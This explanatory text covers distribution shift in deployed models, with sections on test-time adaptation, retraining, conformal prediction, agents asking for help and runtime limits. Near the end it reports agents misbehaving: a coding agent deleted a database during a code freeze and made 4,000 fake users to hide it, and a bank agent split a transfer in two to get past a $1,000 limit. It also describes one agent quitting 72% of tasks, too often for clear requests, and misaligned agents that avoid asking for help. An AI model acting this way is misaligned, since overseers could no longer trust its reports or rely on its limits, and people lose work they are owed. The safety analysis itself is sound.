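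Colored MNIST is an exception to the similar averages. In this dataset, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next, which is the kind of shift IRM was designed for. When the researchers chose settings using labelled cases from the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training reached 58.5%. Both scored about 52% when the validation cases came from the training domains instead. IRM could find the stable feature, but choosing the right settings required labels from the hidden domain, which the method was meant to do without.

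Later evidence gives little reason to change the default. The tests of 45 methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, described earlier, found no advantage for robust algorithms on tabular data either. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that this may be because many methods add a penalty for features that vary between domains, and reducing the penalty can raise the ordinary training error enough to cancel the benefit. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising that error. Changing the starting model can matter more, as it did for the larger, more broadly pretrained BiT classifiers described earlier. Developers should therefore probably work on the base model and collect data from more sites first, and use a special objective only when they have a specific reason to expect its assumption to hold.

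### Adapting the model while it runs

Sometimes the company has no access to the training data and no time to collect labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a classifier using only the inputs it receives. Their method reduces the entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is high when the model is unsure and low when it is confident. Two equally likely answers give 0.69, and probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. For each batch of inputs, Tent does the following:

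1. It calculates the mean and spread of each internal feature over the batch, and uses them in place of the values from training to put the features on a standard scale.
2. The model makes its predictions.
3. Tent slightly changes a scale and an offset for each feature to lower the average entropy. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the change affects the next batch.

The first step can undo a simple distortion. If fog raises a feature by the same amount on every image, subtracting the new mean removes the change. On small images with severe distortions, the first step reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and lowering the entropy reduced it further to 14.3%. Lowering the entropy helped more on ImageNet-C, a collection of distorted photographs, where the error rate was 49.9% with new feature statistics alone and 44.0% with the full Tent method.

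Lowering entropy makes the model more confident in the answers it already prefers, so it helps only if those answers are mostly right. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained on labelled old images and unlabelled new ones together reached 38.7%.

### Why correlated streams break it

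The test images in those experiments were shuffled. But a camera or an accounts department receives similar cases together, which can make both parts of the method fail.

Suppose a feature is about 10 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the model predicts "cat" when the standardised feature is positive. In a batch with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the mean is about 5, so cats get positive values and dogs get negative ones. In a batch of only cats, the mean is about 10, so the model classifies the roughly half that fall below it as dogs. It would have classified every cat correctly using the statistics from training.

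Entropy has a related weakness. For a single input, the easiest way to lower it is to put all the probability on the model's current answer. Tent is supposed to avoid this by making the same adjustment for a whole batch, since varied inputs have different correct answers. But when nearly all the inputs belong to one class, favouring that class lowers the entropy of the whole batch. This preference carries over to the next batch, which may contain other classes.

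Two methods from 2022, NOTE and LAME, address correlated streams. NOTE adapts the model on a small memory of recent inputs, balanced across predicted classes. LAME adjusts only the model's output probabilities and leaves its parameters unchanged, so errors can't build up in the weights.

Other methods are designed to avoid learning from unreliable inputs. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA updates only on inputs with low entropy, and SAR looks for parameter values where small changes barely affect the entropy. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) still lists error accumulation as a problem with minimising entropy. For example, confident mistakes pass EATA's filter because their entropy is low.

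A company that wants to use such a method should replay past inputs in their original order and compare the adapted model with a frozen copy. Shuffling the inputs would hide failures caused by their order, which are the most important ones to find. The company should also keep the original parameters so it can restore them if the adapted model gets worse.

### When to retrain

With enough labels from deployment, ordinary retraining handles covariate, label and concept shift alike. The main decision is when to do it.

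| Policy | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | The data drift slowly and steadily | A sudden change just after retraining lasts until the next date |
| After an alarm | Changes are rare and sudden | Few labelled cases from after the change exist yet |
| Continually | Changes are fast and labels arrive quickly | The model can forget, and no fixed version exists to test |

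Suppose drift raises the error rate by half a percentage point a month, labels take two months to arrive, and the company retrains every three months. A newly trained model's latest labels are already two months old, so its excess error starts at 1 point and grows to 2.5 before the next retraining, averaging 1.75. Monthly retraining reduces the average to 1.25, but even continual retraining can't get it below 1. The company would gain more by getting labels sooner, for example by having staff check a random sample of payments each week instead of waiting for suppliers to complain.

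Cost also limits how often it makes sense to retrain. If the company processes 10,000 invoices a month and each mistake costs €20, half a point of drift adds €1,000 to the monthly bill for every month since the last retraining. Suppose one round of retraining and testing costs €8,000. With $T$ months between rounds, the average monthly cost is

$$\frac{8{,}000}{T} + 500\,T,$$

which is lowest at four months. If automated tests reduced the cost of a round to €2,000, the best interval would be two months. The label delay adds the same amount whatever the interval, so it doesn't affect the choice.

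After a sudden change, the problem is how to combine a few new cases with many old ones. If the company adds 300 new cases to 10,000 old ones, the new cases have only 3% of the influence on training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues instead minimise

$$\alpha\,\hat R_Q(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat R_P(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the new cases. Apart from sampling error, this can differ from the deployment risk by at most $(1-\alpha)(D+\lambda)$. If $D+\lambda$ is 50 points, the limit is 48.5 points at $\alpha = 3\%$ and 25 at $\alpha = 50\%$. A larger $\alpha$ also makes the result depend more on chance, since 300 cases then have half the influence. In their experiments on classifying opinions in text, an intermediate $\alpha$ did better than using only old data, using only new data or counting every case equally. A company can choose $\alpha$ by testing several values on new cases that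 it kept out of training.

Choosing how far back the training data should go involves the same trade-off as choosing a monitor's window. No window helps if the model itself causes the shift and repeated retraining never converges, as with the congestion forecast.

### Forgetting and outdated safety tests

Neural networks tend to get worse at old tasks when trained on new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a company retrains its invoice-reading model only on this spring's invoices, the model may get worse at reading the annual statements that return in December. Including older documents in each round of retraining reduces the risk. The company also needs a fixed test set that includes rare documents like these statements, because the error rate on spring invoices wouldn't reveal the loss.

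Continual learning could also weaken safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a model's refusals are stored in the same weights that continual learning changes. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when someone objects. The safety report from before its release then no longer describes it accurately, even though nobody attacked it.

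This argument comes without experiments, and Plaut found more reassuringly that an average of 84% of the safety gain survived one round of helpfulness training. But a continually learning model goes through many rounds. If each round preserved 84% of the remaining gain, only 17% would be left after ten. Nobody has shown that losses compound this way, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the safety tests.

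Repeating these checks is difficult if the model never stops changing. At 10,000 payments a month, the company makes about 330 a day, barely more than the 300 it has to check to claim that fewer than 1% go wrong. If the model changed every day, staff would have to check nearly every payment to support that claim for each version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that testing a model while it learns could teach it to pass the tests. Its suggestions include limiting how far a model may drift before someone re-evaluates it, logging what it learned, and using separate components for safety behaviour and new learning, though it acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

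A simpler solution is to collect changes into numbered versions. The deployed model stays fixed while a copy learns from new data, and the copy replaces it only after passing the same tests. The company adapts more slowly, but it always knows which model its test results apply to and can return to the previous one. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers of large language models were working this way in January 2026, keeping training and use separate. The Initiative considers continual learning at that scale still some way off.

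### Changing the context of a language model

A company can often adapt a language model to a shift without any training, by changing its prompt. Suppose the tax office introduces a new code for some purchases. The company can add the rule and two worked examples to the invoice agent's instructions the same day. This corrects a concept shift before any labels arrive, because the company already knows the new rule. It works only if the model applies the rule correctly and consistently, which the company can test on a few dozen invoices.

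Context is also easier to repair than weights. If a document that the agent retrieves contains a mistake, someone can delete it, but there is no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. An agent's behaviour can still change while its weights stay the same. If it saves notes after each task, a false note about a supplier's bank details could affect every later payment. The company should therefore save versions of the instructions and notes, and repeat its tests when they change substantially.

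Fine-tuning on recent cases makes more sense when the change is hard to describe, for example when thousands of invoices arrive in a new layout and the agent keeps confusing two fields. The training data need careful selection, because payments that staff approved without checking would teach the agent to repeat its own mistakes. Staff in a hurry may also dismiss its requests for approval, and training on those decisions would teach it to ask less often. The new model then needs the general safety tests again, as it would after any narrow fine-tuning.

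## Limiting harm when a shift cannot be corrected

A company can correct a model after a shift only if it knows, or can safely assume, what the right answers are. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), argues that some shifts leave the right answers unclear. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients, but is then used where a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even good. All three fit the training data, so no training method could use those data to determine which is right.

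Developers could add vases to the training data, but they can't add every object, and some situations don't exist yet at training time. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) likewise concludes that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may meet. Having a person check every action would be slow and take too many people. Plaut therefore wants systems to detect unfamiliar situations and either ask for help or do something safe, such as taking no action.

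### Prediction sets and abstention

A model can show its uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction chooses the size of these sets so that they contain the right answer with a stated frequency, called the coverage. Take a model that estimates how many days a patient will stay in hospital:

1. Collect 99 past patients who were not in the training data, and calculate how far off the model's estimate was for each.
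2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 3 days.
3. For a new patient, give every length of stay within 3 days of the model's estimate.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the hundred, by the earlier argument about ranks. This holds for any model, although a bad one will produce very wide sets.

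With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the set can contain "ill", "healthy" or both. A hospital could accept the model's answer when the set contains only one and send the patient to a doctor otherwise (abstention). Even with 90% coverage, fewer than 90% of the automatic answers may be right. Suppose that for 1,000 patients, 400 sets contain both answers, 600 contain one, and 100 miss the right answer. A set with both answers can't miss, so all 100 misses are among the 600 automatic answers, which gives an error rate of 17%. The hospital has to measure this error rate separately from coverage.

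Coverage can also fall after a shift. If the sets cover 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, a population with 10% hard cases gets 90% coverage. At the specialist clinic, where half the cases are hard, coverage is 70%. A patient from the clinic is not exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the argument about ranks no longer applies.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) mention two earlier fixes. One gives each past case the importance weight from the previous section, which again requires a pure covariate shift and accurate weights. The other widens the prediction sets enough to allow for any shift up to a chosen size, which requires knowing how large the shift could be.

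### Adjusting the sets after each error

Gibbs and Candès' own method needs neither. It changes the width of the sets according to whether recent ones contained the right answer. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the user will accept, and $\alpha_t$ the setting the method uses for case $t$. A lower setting gives wider sets. After each case,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

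where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and the step size from their experiments, $\gamma = 0.005$, three cases might go like this:

| Case | Setting | Did the set contain the answer? | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | No | 9.55% |
| 2 | 9.55% | Yes | 9.60% |
| 3 | 9.60% | No | 9.15% |

A miss lowers the setting by 0.45 points and a success raises it by 0.05, so the two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes. If a sudden shift caused 23 misses in a row, the setting would fall below zero. The method would then include every possible answer, which can't miss, so the setting would rise again.

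Since the setting can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the misses can't stay above or below the target forever. Over $T$ cases, starting from a setting of $\alpha_1$,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

In this example the right-hand side is $181/T$. However the data change, the share of misses can differ from the target by at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about 1.8 points after 10,000.

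The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary one. If a tenth of a company's invoices come from new suppliers, the sets could miss all of those and cover all the rest, and coverage would still be 90%. The method also needs the right answer after each case. A hospital learns a patient's length of stay only at discharge, and by then it may have admitted many more patients.

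The method can work well when true outcomes become known quickly. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would move each day. They examined 12 stocks and showed four for which fixed settings clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed setting fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%, varying about as much as would be expected by chance.

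### When an agent should ask for help

An agent can abstain and hand the decision to a person, but this takes the person's time. If checking a payment costs €2 and a mistake costs €20, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a mistake costs €20,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Hardly anyone can estimate a probability that precisely after a shift, so the agent needs some other sign to ask.

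Researchers have tested possible signs in CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to jump over gaps and avoid enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent gets the same reward whether it learns to reach the coin or the wall behind it. When the coin is elsewhere, the trained agent usually ignores it and goes to the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

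More varied training can fix this failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found it when it was elsewhere in the level. But a developer has to know that the coin's position will change, and that kind of knowledge was missing in the vase example.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues left the training unchanged and let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which had trained on levels with the coin in random places. In one group of methods, the first agent asked for help when its action probabilities suggested that it was unsure. In another, it asked when an anomaly detector flagged the screen image or the agent's internal representation.

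All the methods did better than never asking. But the agents that relied on action probabilities mostly asked after reaching the wall, when they had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as the anomaly detector.

Trinh and colleagues trained two methods on the test levels, which a real developer couldn't do, to find out how much better a method could perform. Both far outperformed the others. The one that used the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin, so a detector that used only that representation could not detect that the coin had moved.

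Plaut reports similar results from a 2026 follow-up, in which the helper took over for the rest of the level. Anomaly detectors and ensembles of models did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. The two best methods were simple: one asked when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and the other asked with the same small probability at every step. The second works like a loose time limit. If the probability is 1% per step, the chance that the agent has asked is 18% by step 20 and 63% by step 100, so it asks mostly on levels that are taking too long.

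As Plaut points out, the time limit works here only because going to the wall does no harm. A time limit wouldn't stop an agent from paying a forged invoice, because the agent finishes that task quickly.

### A guarantee for agents that ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can provably prevent irreparable mistakes by asking for help. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the chance of avoiding it over $T$ steps is the product $\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them. The total risk therefore has to stay small, which a low average error rate does not guarantee.

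If the right behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks a mentor (a person or another system) for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if situations are IID and the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent in the others. The agent can't ask about most regions, so it has to guess in them.

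Asking works under stronger assumptions:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. (For some classes, the situations also must not be too concentrated in a few places.)
- The mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $d$ apart, using the action for $x'$ in $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$.
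- The mentor always answers before anything happens.

The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers. It asks for help at random, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one where the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, and so does the difference between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

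How fast this happens depends on $n$, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the difference shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million steps, these rates correspond to a difference of 1 percentage point and questions on 10% of steps with one feature, and to 52 points and 72% of steps with ten. Describing an invoice and its emails takes far more than ten numbers, so this result doesn't show that the invoice agent would ask few enough questions to be practical.

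The method also has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The CoinRun detectors failed at a much cruder version of this task, in which they only had to detect that a coin had moved.

A guarantee relative to the mentor also offers little protection if the mentor is often wrong. If busy staff approve one in five of the forged invoices that the agent refers to them, the company still pays those invoices. Requests also tend to arrive together, because a shift makes many cases unfamiliar at once. An agent that normally refers 1% of 10,000 monthly payments gives staff 100 to check, but a new invoice layout could raise that to thousands. Plaut argues that companies shouldn't deploy high-stakes agents that they can't at least partly supervise, though he accepts that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway.

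If help is slow, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. The invoice agent can hold a payment, but a car on a motorway can't just stop. Plaut also describes a result for agents that have no mentor but can abstain. This result assumes the situations the agent meets in use are IID, so it doesn't cover deployments that keep changing.

### Letting language-model agents quit

A simpler approach is to tell an agent that it may stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 language models on the 144 ToolEmu tasks described earlier. They added an instruction to quit if the agent couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, but not if another action was definitely safe or it could safely find out more.

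With the stronger prompt, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. The weaker prompt, which only mentioned that the agent could quit, raised safety by 0.17. In one example, an agent had to send a user's bitcoin to an address in a note, but the note contained two. With the weaker prompt, the agent recognised the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. With the stronger prompt, it stopped and asked which address was right.

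The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the average includes open models that seldom quit. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. That is still a good trade-off on these tasks, but every task leaves out something important, so quitting is often the right response. Most of the invoice company's requests are presumably clear, and an agent that quit 72% of those would be useless. The company should also test the prompt on ordinary invoices and count how often the agent stops without a good reason.

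Plaut adds that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be careful. The prompt is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add.

### Limits that don't rely on the agent's doubt

All these methods fail if the agent doesn't report its uncertainty. The agent may not recognise the problem, as in CoinRun, or may conceal it. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help, and he intends his approach for training agents, not for detecting misaligned ones after release. A company therefore also needs limits that hold whatever the agent does.

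| Measure | Example for the invoice agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the conditions of use | It handles only suppliers the company has paid before | Removes some cases from $Q$ |
| Limiting tools | It can't change bank details, and the payment software enforces a daily limit | Caps the loss |
| Staged release | It starts with 5% of payments | Limits how many cases a fault affects before someone notices |
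| Rollback | Payments wait 24 hours, and the old version stays available | Makes more mistakes repairable |
| Fallback | Staff pay invoices by hand after an alarm | Replaces the model's risk under $Q$ with the staff's |

*Conditions of use.* A system's operational design domain, as Hodge and colleagues use the term, is the set of conditions in which its developers have argued that it is safe. The safety claims do not apply outside it. If the specialist clinic used its model only for the easy half of its patients and left the rest to doctors, the model's error rate would fall from 17% to 2%. But someone has to recognise the hard cases, and if a tenth of them reach the model anyway, its error rate would be 4.7%. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also have gaps inside its permitted domain, for example where training data were scarce.

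Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that limits on an agent's tools and losses belong in the software around the model. A list of permitted tools stays the same however unusual the inputs become. They recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, blocking unknown actions by default and referring those actions to a person. They cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze and then created 4,000 fake users to hide it. Withholding permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion.

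If software limits the loss from any single payment to $B$, the average loss per payment is at most $B$ under every $Q$. A limit also makes test results more precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can estimate the average loss from 10,000 independent test payments to within about €1,360 if one mistake can cost €100,000, and to within about €14 if the limit is €1,000. The estimate still applies only to the distribution that the test payments came from.

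The company should limit the agent's total daily payments as well as each individual payment. In the bank experiment described earlier, an agent got around a $1,000 limit by making two transfers. If the agent can pay at most €5,000 a day and staff need three days to notice a problem, the company can lose at most €15,000.

Ng and colleagues also want software to check that a task is complete instead of relying on the agent's report. For a payment, it could match the bank statement to the invoice. They found such a requirement documented for only 2 of the 12 public agent systems they examined.

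*Staged release.* Suppose the new agent mishandles 5% of payments. In a month with 10,000 payments, a full release would lead to about 500 mistakes, while using the agent for only 5% of payments would lead to about 25, which is enough to reveal the problem. If the company chooses those payments at random, it also gets its first sample from the real $Q$. Starting with the easiest suppliers is safer, but the company learns little about how the agent would handle the rest. Some harms appear only at full scale. For example, rerouting all of a network's traffic may congest other links even if rerouting 1% does not.

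Rolling back to the previous version helps if an update caused the problem, but if the world has changed, the old version may do no better. Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done. *Embodied Science* (2026) makes this point about automated laboratories, where a wrong step can permanently alter materials and instruments. It adds that a series of steps can become dangerous even if each is permissible alone, so a safety check has to consider the whole plan.

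Delaying an action can leave time to repair a mistake, which lowers the earlier bound on an agent's extra loss. For example, a wrong payment costs far less if staff can cancel it within 24 hours than if it has already left the account.

A fallback works only if it can handle the load. If a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices and has dismissed the staff who used to pay them, switching off the agent stops all payments, so managers will hesitate to switch it off. Occasional practice with the agent off would show whether the remaining staff can cope.

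### What EU and US rules require

The law also requires precautions like these for some uses. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk. The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Duty |
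|---|---|
| 10 | The provider's data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use |
| 15 | If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs |
| 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
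| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a post-market monitoring plan |

Article 10 directly addresses the difference between $P$ and $Q$ but doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable. The duty on feedback loops is written for systems that continue to learn, so it doesn't clearly cover feedback from a fixed model whose forecasts change people's behaviour.

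These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028.

A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

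The maker of a scan classifier could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and state in advance which tests each version has to pass. This suits shifts that the manufacturer expects, but a significant change outside the plan usually needs a new submission to the FDA. Until the FDA has reviewed the submission, the manufacturer may have to restrict the device to the scanners it already handles well.
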